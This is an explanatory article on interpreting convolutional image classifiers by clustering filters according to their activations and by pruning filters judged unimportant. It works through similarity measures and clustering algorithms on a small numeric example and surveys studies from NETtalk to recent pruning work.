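# Clustering filters by activation and pruning unimportant filters to understand convolutional networks

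## Filters, feature maps and the two procedures

A convolutional neural network is a computer model, used mostly on images, that detects patterns by sliding small grids of numbers, called filters, across its input. An image classifier of this type takes in pixels and outputs a score for each category in its training data, using hundreds or thousands of filters stacked in layers. Training sets the numbers in the filters from labelled examples. Nobody decides in advance what a given filter will detect, so anyone who wants to know how the classifier reaches its scores has to work it out after training.

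Examining filters one by one is slow because there are so many. InceptionV1, a Google classifier that researchers have studied closely, has around 10,000. Two procedures reduce this to a number a person can examine. Clustering groups filters that respond alike, so an investigator can study each group as a whole. Pruning removes the filters that seem to matter little and leaves a smaller network to study.

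### From pixels to class scores

*Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, from the lecture notes for Stanford University's computer vision course CS231n, describes a network small enough to follow from end to end. Its input is a 32 × 32 pixel colour image from CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten categories. The computer stores the image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue.

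A typical filter in the first layer is five pixels wide, five high and three deep, to cover the three colours. It has 75 weights and one bias. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, then adds up the products and the bias. The sum is large where the image patch matches the pattern in the weights.

The arithmetic is easier to see in one dimension. Suppose a filter with weights 1, 0, −1 and a bias of zero slides along a row of pixels with brightness 8, 8, 2, 2, 2. Its output is 8 − 2 = 6 at the first position, 6 at the second and 0 at the third, so it responds where the row passes from light to dark. On the mirror-image row, 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, its outputs are 0, −6 and −6. The next step is the nonlinearity, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. After the ReLU, this filter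 outputs only zeros for an edge that runs from dark to light.

Written out for filter *j* at position (*x*, *y*), where *p* is the patch of input under the filter, *w* the weights and *b* the bias, the response is

$$a_j(x,y) = \max\big(0,\; w_j \cdot p(x,y) + b_j\big)$$

The grid of these responses over all positions is the filter's feature map. Its width is (*W* − *F* + 2*P*)/*S* + 1, where *W* is the width of the input, *F* is the width of the filter, *P* is the width of the border of zeros that the designer adds around the image, and *S* is the step by which the filter moves. For an image 32 pixels wide and a filter 5 pixels wide, with a border of two zeros and a step of one pixel, the width is (32 − 5 + 4)/1 + 1 = 32, so the map is as large as the image.

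A layer with twelve filters therefore turns the three colour grids into twelve feature maps. A pooling step then halves the width and height of each map, commonly by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Finally, a fully connected layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of all the remaining numbers, and the network outputs the class with the highest score.

| Stage | Size of output | Learned numbers |
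|---|---|---|
| Image | 32 × 32 × 3 | none |
| Convolution with 12 filters | 32 × 32 × 12 | 912 |
| ReLU | 32 × 32 × 12 | none |
| Pooling | 16 × 16 × 12 | none |
| Fully connected layer | 10 scores | 30,730 |

Practical classifiers have many convolutional layers, and from the second onwards the input to a filter is the stack of feature maps from the layer before. A filter three pixels wide that reads twelve maps has 3 × 3 × 12 = 108 weights, which amount to twelve separate 3 × 3 grids, one per incoming map. Each of these grids is a kernel. If *M* stands for an incoming map, *K* for a kernel and ∗ for the sliding operation, the feature map of filter *k* in the second layer is

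$$M'_k = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{j} K_{kj} * M_j\Big)$$

Each incoming map adds one term to the sum, and its kernel determines what that term does. In *Zoom In*, their study of InceptionV1, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) explain that activity in an earlier filter excites a later one through a positive weight and inhibits it through a negative weight. All the weights between two convolutional layers form a four-dimensional array. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) read this array by fixing one input filter and one output filter, which leaves a single small grid. They found that the weights of one InceptionV1 filter that responds to cars broadly favour window patterns positioned above wheel patterns. First-layer filters usually detect edges and patches of colour, and later layers repeatedly combine these features until filters respond to cars and dog heads.

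### What "neuron" means

Most papers that try to explain these networks use "neuron" or "unit" for a whole filter together with its feature map, as Olah and colleagues do when they describe a 5 × 5 set of weights linking two neurons. Others count every position in every map as a separate neuron. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) counts this way and reports 650,000 neurons for the classifier now known as AlexNet. Its five convolutional layers have 1,376 filters in total (96, 256, 384, 384 and 256). Counted by filters, AlexNet is much smaller than InceptionV1, although its published neuron count is higher.

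*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) distinguishes a neuron, which is one position in one feature map, from a channel, which is the entire map. The distinction matters when recording an activation, the size of a filter's response, because the activation may belong to one position or summarise a whole image, for instance as the average or maximum over the map. Two filters can respond strongly to nearly the same images but at different positions within them.

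### Clustering and pruning

To cluster filters, an investigator runs a set of probe images through the trained network and records how strongly each filter responds to each image. A similarity measure compares these records pair by pair, and a clustering algorithm groups filters with similar records. Investigators hope that each cluster will have a common subject, such as fur or wheels, so that a few dozen cluster descriptions can replace thousands of filter descriptions. Some filters don't fit a single subject because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Activations also show only what a filter responds to, not how the next layer's kernels use its feature map, so two filters with matching activations can push a class score in opposite directions.

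In pruning, the investigator gives every filter an importance score that estimates how much the network depends on it, then removes the lowest-scoring filters and examines the rest. On this view, the remaining filters are the part of the network that the task needs. In *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks with Applications in Interpretability*, Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2021) argue for pruning on the grounds that people usually explain these networks by visualizing their filters, so a network with fewer filters and nearly the same accuracy is easier to explain.

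Papers on pruning involve three operations that are easy to confuse. The first is ablation, which switches a filter off during a test, usually by setting its feature map to zero. The investigator records the effect on accuracy or on a particular class score, then switches the filter back on, leaving the network unchanged.

Pruning deletes the filter permanently. In *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016) also remove the filter's feature map and the kernel applied to that map in every filter of the next layer. They then copy the remaining weights into a new, smaller network. In the CIFAR-10 example above, pruning one of the twelve filters deletes its 76 numbers and the 2,560 weights that the fully connected layer applied to its map, 256 for each of the ten classes. Before any further training, the scores are the same as under ablation to zero.

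Fine-tuning is the further training that usually follows pruning. It adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the removed filters, and Li and colleagues ran it for a quarter as many passes through the data as the original training. Ablation and pruning leave the surviving filters unchanged, but fine-tuning can alter them. This matters for explaining the original network, because a filter inspected after fine-tuning may have taken over a function it did not perform before.

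### Accuracy is the engineer's test

Vadera and Ameen (2021) surveyed more than 150 studies in *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* and described the common aim as smaller, more efficient networks that keep their accuracy. Abbasi-Asl and Yu observe that interpretability does not motivate most compression research. Vadera and Ameen also found relatively few methods that rely on similarity or clustering. Filters are an attractive target for pruning because the savings are predictable. Li and colleagues calculated that removing a quarter of a layer's filters saves a quarter of the arithmetic in that layer and a quarter in the next.

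For that purpose, accuracy after pruning is the right measure, but it is much weaker evidence of how the original network worked. Li and colleagues pruned VGG-16, a classifier with 13 convolutional layers, and cut its parameters by 64% and its arithmetic by 34%. After fine-tuning, its error on CIFAR-10 was 6.60%, slightly lower than the original 6.75%. They also trained a network of the same reduced shape from scratch, and its error was 6.88%. The gap was wider for ResNet-56, where the pruned version had an error of 6.94% and the version trained from scratch had 8.69%. Still, the VGG-16 result shows that a network can come within a fraction of a percentage point of the original's error without inheriting any of its weights, so a matching error rate cannot establish that two networks use the same filters in the same way.

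### Origins in the 1980s

Both procedures are older than modern image classifiers. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, trained a network named NETtalk to turn letters into speech sounds. It had a single layer of 80 "hidden" units between its input and output. On average, about a fifth of them were highly active for any given input. A few had an obvious role, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most helped represent several regularities at once.

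Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore analyzed the hidden units together. For each letter-sound pair, such as *c* pronounced as *k*, they averaged each unit's activation, which produced 79 lists of 80 numbers. They then grouped the lists by distance. Vowels separated completely from consonants. The vowels grouped mainly by letter, and the consonants more by sound. Three networks that started from different random weights ended with completely different weights but produced the same hierarchy, apart from details. However, individual units could not be matched across the networks by function.

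This analysis of NETtalk grouped the inputs rather than the units. In a table with 79 rows for the letter-sound pairs and 80 columns for the units, it clustered the rows, while clustering filters applies the same idea to the columns. *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1988) also clustered patterns of hidden activity, in networks that predict the next item in a sequence. In early work on trimming networks by hand, designers compared the units themselves, merging those with highly correlated responses and adding their outgoing weights together.

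In 1988 Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, cited the NETtalk analysis as a step towards understanding networks and asked for a better grip on what individual units do. Their answer was to measure the relevance of each unit *i* as the error of the network without it minus the error with it:

$$\rho_i = E_{\text{without } i} - E_{\text{with } i}$$

To define a unit's relevance, they attached an imaginary gate to every unit. With the gate at 1 the unit works normally, and with the gate at 0 it has no influence on the rest of the network, which is now called an ablation. Testing this directly takes a full pass through the training data for each unit, so they estimated the result from the slope of the error as the gate begins to close. They trained the network until its outputs were close enough to the targets, computed the relevance of the units, and removed the least relevant one, then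 repeated these steps until they had removed a number of units chosen beforehand.

Mozer and Smolensky wanted networks that learned faster and performed better on new cases. They also wanted networks that a person could describe by a few rules, and they were willing to give up accuracy for this. They wrote that one might prefer a simple network that is right 95% of the time to a complex one that is always right. One of their test networks had four on-off inputs and had to switch on when the first two were on, or in the special case when all four were off. It used one hidden unit for the rule, with an average relevance of 1.49, and another for the exception, with an average relevance of 0.17. Removing the second unit leaves a network that can be described by the rule alone and handles 15 of the 16 possible inputs.

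Another of their tests shows how much a pruned network can differ from the original. The task was to tell eastbound from westbound toy trains by seven features, and either of two pairs of features was enough. The trained network used nearly all seven. Skeletonization reduced the inputs to one of the two sufficient pairs in all 100 runs, whereas random removal would have done so 9.5% of the time. The method therefore reliably found a minimal solution, but each pruned network used only one of the two available rules, and the original network had used neither rule alone.

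### The order of work

An investigator who uses both procedures on an image classifier first records activations on the probe images and measures how similar the filters' responses are. The investigator then groups the filters and finds out what each group responds to. Next, the investigator scores the filters for importance, prunes in rounds and inspects those that remain, or narrows the search to the filters behind a single class or feature. Finally, the investigator checks whether a removable filter duplicates others, whether filters that respond alike also have the same effect on the output, and whether the pruned network still explains the original.

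## Measuring how alike two filters behave

To compare two filters, researchers convert each filter's feature maps into a list of numbers and apply a formula to the two lists. Each step of the conversion discards some of the information in the feature maps, so two filters that differ only in the discarded information will look identical under any formula.

### Which images to use

Most researchers take probe images from the network's training data, or from similar images held back for testing. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four classifiers modelled on AlexNet, starting each from different random weights. They recorded every filter's responses to all 50,000 validation images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

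The alternative is to compare filters on a small set of images chosen for them. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) uses reference images selected for each filter. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, split the dataset into blocks and take the image from each block that excites a unit most. They don't rely on the single strongest image because it can mislead. For example, the "Siberian husky" output of the classifier ResNet18 peaked on an image from the "dogsled" category. A person can look through a few dozen such images and see what two filters have in common. However, as Bykov and colleagues acknowledge, the strongest images don't show what excites a filter moderately or suppresses it.

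### Before or after the ReLU

Reversing the weights of the edge filter, from 1, 0, −1 to −1, 0, 1, gives a second filter whose output is the negative of the first's at every position. Each filter's output therefore determines the other's exactly before the ReLU, but after it the two are never active at the same position.

Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016) found in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* that most filters in AlexNet's first layer are nearly opposite to another filter in the same layer. Their explanation is that the ReLU erases the negative half of each filter's response, so the network has to learn a second filter to recover it.

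Values recorded after the ReLU are the usual choice because the next layer receives them. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used these values in CNNVis, a program for viewing groups of filters, because the specialists who helped design it were interested in them. Recording before the ReLU preserves differences among negative values, but the rest of the network never receives those differences.

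### From a feature map to a number

A feature map has hundreds or thousands of positions. *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* (Wu, He and Songdechakraiwut, 2025) lists three ways to reduce it to one number: the maximum, the mean, and the mean of the squares. A 3 × 3 map with a single 9 among zeros has a mean of 1, and so does a map filled with 1s, so the mean does not distinguish a small, strong response from a faint one spread over the whole image. The maximum and the mean square do, since each is 9 for the first map and 1 for the second.

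All three discard position. On a row with a light bar in the middle, 2, 2, 8, 8, 2, 2, the two edge filters output 0, 0, 6, 6 and 6, 6, 0, 0 after the ReLU, so both means are 3. Over a set of such bars with varying brightness, the two means would always be equal, although the filters never activate at the same position.

Li, Yosinski and colleagues avoided this by treating each position in each image as a separate observation. First-layer maps in their networks are 55 × 55, so the 50,000 images gave each first-layer filter about 151 million values. This comparison is strict. It treats a filter for dogs' ears and a filter for dogs' noses as different because they respond a few pixels apart, even though they respond to many of the same photographs.

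Other methods keep part of the spatial information. *Hierarchical Spatio-Channel Clustering for Efficient Model Compression in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) divides each map into regions and compares filters within each one, so two filters can be alike in some regions but not others. *Channel DropBlock* (2021) tests a measure that smooths each map and keeps only the coordinates of its peak. This discards the strength of the response and groups filters that peak at the same place, even if they detect different patterns there.

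Summed maps can also be used to compare filters. *In situ TensorView* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2018) adds up each filter's maps over a whole batch, pixel by pixel, which keeps positions but loses the differences between images. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, the paper reports two groups of similar filters among the 16 in the first layer, one of three filters and one of two, with correlations of about 0.97 to 0.99. Some of that similarity probably comes from the summing. The digits sit in the middle of the frame, so filters that respond to different strokes can all produce summed maps with a bright centre.

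### One value per image or one per class

Suppose an investigator has recorded the spatial mean of four filters' maps on four images:

| Filter | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 12 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Each row is one filter's list. With a full training set the lists become very long, and Liu and colleagues judged direct comparison too slow. CNNVis therefore averages each filter's activation over all the images in a class. If class *c* has *N*<sub>c</sub> training images *s*, and *a*<sub>n</sub>(*s*) is the activation of filter *n* on image *s*, then

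$$a_n(c) = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{s \in c} a_n(s)$$

and the filter's list is its average for class 1, class 2 and so on. For the CIFAR-10 classifier that Liu and colleagues studied, this shortens each list from 50,000 numbers to ten.

Class averaging discards all variation within a class. If images 1 and 2 belong to one class and images 3 and 4 to another, A's list becomes (2, 1) and C's becomes (1.5, 0.5). The two lists now look very similar, even though, in the first class, A responds only to image 1 and C only to image 2.

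Comparing filters by class averages may have caused a mistake that a CNNVis user corrected by hand. In an early layer, the program had put a filter for a patch of colour in a cluster of mostly stripe filters. Both patterns occur in all ten CIFAR-10 classes, so class averages do little to separate them. Averages should work better in later layers, where filters respond to features of particular classes. *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) also compared neurons by their responses to different classes and found that they become less correlated and more specialized in higher layers.

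### The formulas

Write *a*<sub>it</sub> for the activation of filter *i* on image *t*, and *ā*<sub>i</sub> for its mean over all *N* images. The covariance of filters *i* and *j* is

$$\mathrm{cov}(i,j) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(a_{it}-\bar a_i)(a_{jt}-\bar a_j)$$

It is positive when the two filters tend to be above their own averages on the same images. Pearson correlation divides the covariance by the two standard deviations, *s*<sub>i</sub> and *s*<sub>j</sub>, so that it always lies between −1 and 1:

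$$r(i,j) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(i,j)}{s_i\, s_j}$$

Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two lists without subtracting the means, and Euclidean distance adds up the squared differences:

$$\cos(i,j) = \frac{\sum_t a_{it}a_{jt}}{\sqrt{\sum_t a_{it}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t a_{jt}^2}} \qquad d(i,j) = \sqrt{\sum_t (a_{it}-a_{jt})^2}$$

The last measure uses only the set *T*<sub>i</sub> of images that activate filter *i* most strongly, for instance its top 200. The overlap, or Jaccard index, is the number of images in both sets divided by the number in either:

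$$J(i,j) = \frac{|T_i \cap T_j|}{|T_i \cup T_j|}$$

*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) applies the same index to the sets of all inputs that activate each neuron. This version is the practical one for our example because it has only four images, and the last column below shows the results.

| Pair | Covariance | Correlation | Cosine | Distance | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
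| A, B | 11.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8.94 | 1.00 |
| A, C | −1.33 | −0.49 | 0.14 | 5.10 | 0.33 |
| A, D | −2.50 | −0.52 | 0.00 | 6.71 | 0.00 |
| B, C | −4.00 | −0.49 | 0.14 | 13.34 | 0.33 |
| B, D | −7.50 | −0.52 | 0.00 | 14.32 | 0.00 |
| C, D | −1.67 | −0.47 | 0.00 | 5.92 | 0.00 |

B is three times A, so their correlation and cosine are both 1. By Euclidean distance, however, A is closer to C (5.10) than to B (8.94). Clustering raw activations by Euclidean distance therefore tends to group filters more by how strongly they respond than by what they respond to.

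Li, Yosinski and colleagues found that the average activations of filters in the same layer differ by a factor of ten to a hundred, so they chose correlation, which does not depend on scale. A filter's average activation is also a poor guide to what it detects. In one of their networks, a second-layer filter for horizontal lines averaged 121.8, while similar filters in two of the other networks averaged about 27.

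One argument for keeping the scale of activations, cited by Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) in *Clustering units in neural networks*, is that covariance is more meaningful than correlation because the directions in which activations vary most have more effect on learning. But they worried that a few highly variable units would dominate the result, so they ran their analysis both with and without normalization.

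Standardizing each list to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before computing the distance removes the problem with Euclidean distance. The distance is then √(2(*N* − 1)(1 − *r*)), which depends only on the correlation *r* and the number of images *N*. It is 0 between A and B, and 2.99 between A and C.

Cosine and correlation differ most for filters that respond to everything. The lists (10, 12, 10, 10) and (12, 10, 10, 10) have a cosine of 0.99 because all their values are large, but a correlation of −0.33 because the filters peak on different images. Cosine also shows the effect of class averaging on A and C most clearly, rising from 0.14 on the four images to 0.99 on the two class averages.

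Overlap discards all differences in strength within the sets. A filter with activations (2, 0, 4, 0) would overlap completely with A, although their correlation is only 0.64.

More elaborate formulas than correlation have so far changed the results little. Correlation can miss relationships that do not follow a straight line, so Li, Yosinski and colleagues matched filters between networks again using mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one filter's activation from the other's, whatever the shape of the relationship. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

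Bykov and colleagues tested several similarity measures on the output units of trained classifiers, which have known class names. They checked whether units rated as similar also had names with related meanings, where 1 would mean complete agreement. Over eight ImageNet classifiers, Pearson correlation averaged 0.43. Spearman correlation, which replaces activations by their ranks, averaged 0.40, and a distance between standardized activations averaged 0.41. Their own measure, based on how all the units in the layer respond to the images that activate each unit most strongly, reached 0.50. The scores are moderate partly because things with related names can look quite different. No comparable test exists for the filters inside a network, because they have no class names.

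### Signed and absolute correlation

Wu and colleagues use the absolute value of the correlation, and Lange and colleagues the absolute value of the covariance, so a correlation of −0.9 counts as much as one of 0.9. This makes sense if the goal is to measure whether two units carry related information. Before the ReLU, the two edge filters have a correlation of −1, so each output can be calculated from the other.

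Absolute correlation makes less sense if the investigator wants each cluster to have a common subject. It places A slightly closer to D (0.52) than to C (0.49), even though A and D never respond to the same image and A and C both respond to image 3.

The values near −0.5 in the table do not mean that these filters oppose each other. They come from the small number of images. If two filters each respond to a fraction *p* of the images, with constant strength and never to the same image, their correlation is

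$$r = -\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is −1 when each filter responds to half of the images, but only −0.11 when each responds to a tenth. Adding 96 images on which none of the four filters responds would change the correlation of A and C from −0.49 to 0.13, and that of A and D from −0.52 to −0.01. Strong negative correlations after the ReLU between filters that respond rarely are therefore mostly a sign of too few images. The same formula explains why opposite filters have a weaker negative correlation after the ReLU. On the row 8, 8, 2, 2, 2 and its mirror image, the two edge filters are each active at two of the six positions, so their correlation goes from −1 to −0.5.

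### Comparing weights instead

We can also compare filters by their weights, without using any images. Shang and colleagues did this to find their opposite pairs. They scaled each AlexNet filter to unit length, then looked for the filter in the same layer whose cosine with it was most negative. In the first layer these cosines were clearly negative, whereas for random filters they were close to zero. This difference shrank in deeper layers.

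Comparing filters by their weights does not depend on a choice of probe images, but it can be misleading about how they behave. For example, the filters (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1) detect the same edge one pixel apart, so their feature maps are shifted copies of each other, but the cosine of their weights is −0.5. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) describes *k*-translation correlation, which addresses this problem by allowing one filter to shift before the comparison. It also cites a finding that AlexNet and VGG-16 contain many filters that are highly correlated by this measure.

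A harder problem arises from the second layer onwards, because a weight's effect depends on the feature map it multiplies. Suppose that B's map is three times A's at every position. If one filter in the next layer uses only A's map, with a weight of 3, and another uses only B's, with a weight of 1, their weights have a cosine of 0 but their responses are identical on every image. Conversely, two filters with the same weights but different biases can respond to very different numbers of images.

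Lange and colleagues worked from activity rather than weights. They cite earlier evidence that even very sparse connections between parts of a network do not guarantee that the parts process information separately. They also use gradient-based measures, which describe how small changes in a unit affect the output.

### False likeness, and how a second set of images exposes it

On images 3 and 4 alone, the activations of A, B and C are (2, 0), (6, 0) and (1, 0), and every pair of filters has a correlation of 1.00. With only two images, any two filters have a correlation of either 1 or −1, unless one of them has the same activation on both images. When the investigator adds images 1 and 2 as a second set, the correlation between A and B stays at 1.00, but the correlation between A and C falls to −0.49.

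Four images are still far too few. If two filters had unrelated, normally distributed activations, every correlation between −1 and 1 would be equally likely on four images, so about one pair in twenty would exceed 0.9 by chance. A layer of 256 filters has 32,640 pairs, so it would produce about 1,600 false matches. With 100 images, chance would practically never produce a correlation that high.

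Real activations are not normally distributed, and two rarely active filters can correlate strongly by chance even in a large set of images. If each responds to only one image in a thousand, and it happens to be the same image, their correlation is 1.00. Average activations also vary with the sample. Kazanskii (2026) notes in *FlowGenesis* that a unit's mean activation changes from one training batch to the next partly because the batches contain different examples.

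*Network Compression via Central Filter* (2021) reports that similarities between feature maps on CIFAR-10 are stable enough to estimate from a small number of images. Comparing whole maps helps because each image provides many values. CIFAR-10 also has only ten categories, so a small sample covers most of what filters trained on it respond to. Estimating similarities for a filter that responds to something rare in a larger dataset would require many more images.

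Dead filters, which output zero on every image, have a standard deviation of zero, so the correlation formula divides zero by zero. Lange and colleagues prevent this by keeping the divisor at or above a small positive constant, which gives a dead filter a similarity of zero to every filter. Euclidean distance has no such safeguard, so any two dead filters are at distance 0, a perfect match. In the example, a dead filter would be 4.47 from A, 3.16 from C and 5 from D, closer to each of them than any live filter is.

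*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* sets aside neurons with trivial records before comparing the rest. This may exclude a filter that is inactive only on the chosen images. Filter D, for example, would count as dead if judged only on images 1 to 3.

A biased probe set can make different filters look alike, even if the set is large. Suppose a wheel filter has activations (4, 2, 0, 0) and a road filter has (6, 3, 0, 0) on two street scenes and two photographs of kitchens. Their correlation is 1.00, and adding thousands of similar scenes would barely lower it, because the wheels in these photographs are always on roads. On a second set, with an empty road, a car in a showroom, a street and a forest, the activations might be (0, 4, 3, 0) for the wheel filter and (5, 0, 3, 0) for the road filter, which gives a correlation of −0.33.

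The choice of the second set therefore has to depend on the suspected error. Randomly splitting one collection into halves and keeping only the filter pairs that match in both removes most chance matches. It doesn't remove matches caused by bias in the collection, because both halves have the same gaps.

Bykov and colleagues give an example of such a gap in CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions. One unit in the last convolutional layer of a CLIP network responds to *Star Wars*. ImageNet has no *Star Wars* pictures, so the ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most do not show what it responds to. Any comparison with other units on ImageNet therefore relies on incidental responses. The researchers, however, could identify the unit's subject from synthetic images, made by adjusting pixels until the unit responded strongly.

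They also found a case where a surprising likeness was real. ResNet18's output units for "broom" and "safe" responded strongly to several of the same photographs, which had only a watermark in common. Both units had learned to respond to watermarks. The likeness might well vanish on a second set without watermarks, but it would not be a mere accident of the first set, because it shows what the two units react to.

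## Grouping the filters and working out what each group responds to

A clustering algorithm uses the pairwise similarities between a layer's filters to sort them into a few groups. Common algorithms include k-means, mean shift, agglomerative clustering and modularity maximization. They can produce different groups even for the four filters in the example, whose activations on the four images were (4, 0, 2, 0) for A, (12, 0, 6, 0) for B, (0, 3, 1, 0) for C and (0, 0, 0, 5) for D.

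### K-means

K-means treats each filter's list as a point in space and looks for *K* centres with the points packed closely around them. The investigator chooses *K*, and the algorithm then works as follows:

1. Pick *K* filters at random and use their lists as the first centres.
2. Assign every filter to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the lists assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no filter changes group.

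No round can increase the total squared distance between the filters and their centres. If *z*<sub>i</sub> is the list of filter *i* and *m*<sub>k</sub> is the centre of group *G*<sub>k</sub>, that total is

$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\sum_{i \in G_k} \lVert z_i - m_k \rVert^2$$

When k-means sorts the standardized lists of the four filters into two groups (*K* = 2), the result depends on the first centres. If they are A and C, B joins A because their standardized lists are identical, and D joins C because it is 2.97 from C and 3.02 from A. No filter changes group after that, and *E* is 4.41. If the first centres are C and D, A and B both join C, which is slightly nearer to them than D is. That grouping is also stable, but its *E* is 5.97. Researchers therefore run k-means many times from different starting points and keep the grouping with the lowest *E*.

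In this case, the grouping with the lowest *E* puts C and D together, although they never respond to the same image. They share a group only because *K* = 2 doesn't allow a third group. In a full layer, k-means can likewise put filters that fit nowhere else into a group with no common subject.

K-means is fast enough for thousands of filters. It suits an investigator who has a rough number of groups in mind and expects them to be compact and similar in size. It needs standardized lists. On the raw activations, the best grouping for *K* = 2 puts B by itself and A with C and D, because B's responses are much larger than the other filters' responses.

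### Mean shift

Mean shift needs a radius instead of a number of groups. The algorithm places a window of that radius around each filter's list, averages all the lists inside the window, and moves the window to that average. It repeats the averaging and moving until the window stops. Windows move towards places where many lists lie close together, and filters whose windows stop at the same place form a group.

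CNNVis, the program for viewing groups of filters, has both k-means and mean shift. Liu and colleagues included mean shift for users who do not know how many groups to expect. But the choice of radius can matter as much as the choice of *K*. With a radius of 2.9, mean shift puts A and B together and leaves C and D separate. With a radius of 3, all the windows drift to the same point, so the four filters form one group.

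Mean shift works better on short lists than on long ones. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, points tend to be about equally far apart, so dense regions are hard to find. Mean shift is therefore better suited to the ten class averages that CNNVis computes for CIFAR-10 than to the 1,000 that CNNVis would compute for ImageNet.

### Agglomerative clustering

Agglomerative clustering begins with each filter in its own group. It repeatedly merges the two closest groups and recalculates the distances until one group remains. The mergers form a tree, which the investigator cuts at a chosen distance to get the final groups.

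A common distance between two filters is 1 − *r*, where *r* is their correlation. For the distance between two groups, the algorithm can take every pair with one filter from each group and use the average, smallest, or largest distance. Using the smallest distance tends to build chains. For example, a filter for wheels joins one for round windows, which joins one for eyes, and the resulting group has no common subject.

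In the example, A and B merge at a distance of 0. By average distance, C and D merge next, at 1.47, and the two pairs merge at 1.51. A cut-off of 0.3 merges groups only if their average correlation is at least 0.7, so A and B form one group while C and D each stay separate.

This method is a good choice when the investigator can state how similar two filters must be to be grouped together, and wants a filter with no close match to stay by itself. The tree also makes it easy to compare a coarse grouping with a fine one. However, the algorithm needs the distance between every pair of filters, or about 50 million distances for the 10,000 filters of InceptionV1.

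### Modularity maximization

Modularity comes from the study of networks such as friendships, where researchers look for communities with many links inside them and few between them. To apply it here, the investigator treats each filter as a node and each similarity as the strength of a link. The score of a grouping is

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(S_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right)\delta(g_i, g_j)$$

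*S*<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity of filters *i* and *j*, with a filter's similarity to itself set to zero. *k*<sub>i</sub> is the sum of filter *i*'s similarities to all the others, and 2*m* is the sum of all the *k*<sub>i</sub>. δ is 1 if the two filters are in the same group and 0 otherwise.

The fraction *k*<sub>i</sub>*k*<sub>j</sub>/2*m* is the similarity expected between filters *i* and *j* if every filter kept its total similarity but the links were random. A filter that is moderately similar to everything has a high total, so its similarity to any one filter has to be high to count as evidence of a group.

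Suppose four filters form two pairs, with a similarity of 0.8 within each pair and 0.2 between filters in different pairs. Each filter's total is 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2, so 2*m* is 4.8 and the baseline for any two filters is 1.2 × 1.2 / 4.8 = 0.3. Grouping the filters by pair puts 67% of the similarity within groups, against 50% expected by chance, so *Q* is 0.17. Putting all four in one group always gives a *Q* of 0.

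A real layer has too many possible groupings for any computer to try them all. The number of groupings grows from 15 for four filters to about 52 trillion for 20. A common shortcut starts with each filter in its own group, repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger raises *Q* the most, and stops when no merger raises it. Lange and colleagues compared units by absolute covariance and grouped them by maximizing *Q*.

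Modularity maximization is useful when there is a table of similarities but the number of groups is unknown. The baseline requires similarities that aren't negative, so negative correlations must first be set to zero or replaced by their absolute values. The method also tends to miss small groups in large networks. As 2*m* grows, the baseline between two small groups shrinks towards zero, so merging them raises *Q* even if they are only faintly similar.

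It does poorly on filters A to D as well. With cosine similarity, A and B account for 89% of the similarity totals, so the baseline share of similarity within a group of just those two is 79%. The actual share is 78%, so the highest *Q* comes from adding C to the group.

| Algorithm | Setting | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| K-means, raw lists | *K* = 2 | B / A, C, D |
| K-means, standardized | *K* = 2 | A, B / C, D |
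| K-means, standardized | *K* = 3 | A, B / C / D |
| Mean shift, standardized | radius 2.9 | A, B / C / D |
| Mean shift, standardized | radius 3 | A, B, C, D |
| Agglomerative, average distance | cut-off 0.3 | A, B / C / D |
| Modularity, cosine | none | A, B, C (D can go anywhere) |

### How many groups, and whether there are any

The lowest achievable *E* never rises as *K* increases, and it reaches zero once every distinct list has its own centre, so minimizing *E* cannot determine *K*. One option is to plot *E* against *K* and look for the point where further groups stop helping much. Another is the silhouette score, which compares a filter's average distance to the rest of its own group, *a*<sub>i</sub>, with its average distance to the nearest other group, *b*<sub>i</sub>:

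$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

A score near 1 means the filter fits its group well, and a score near 0 means it could as easily belong to another. For the grouping A, B / C, D, A and B score 1, while C and D score about 0.01. The average score, which people often maximize to choose *K*, is a poor guide here because it is nearly the same for *K* = 2 (0.51) and *K* = 3 (0.50, with filters alone in their groups scoring 0 by convention). The individual scores show much more clearly that C and D fit poorly in their group.

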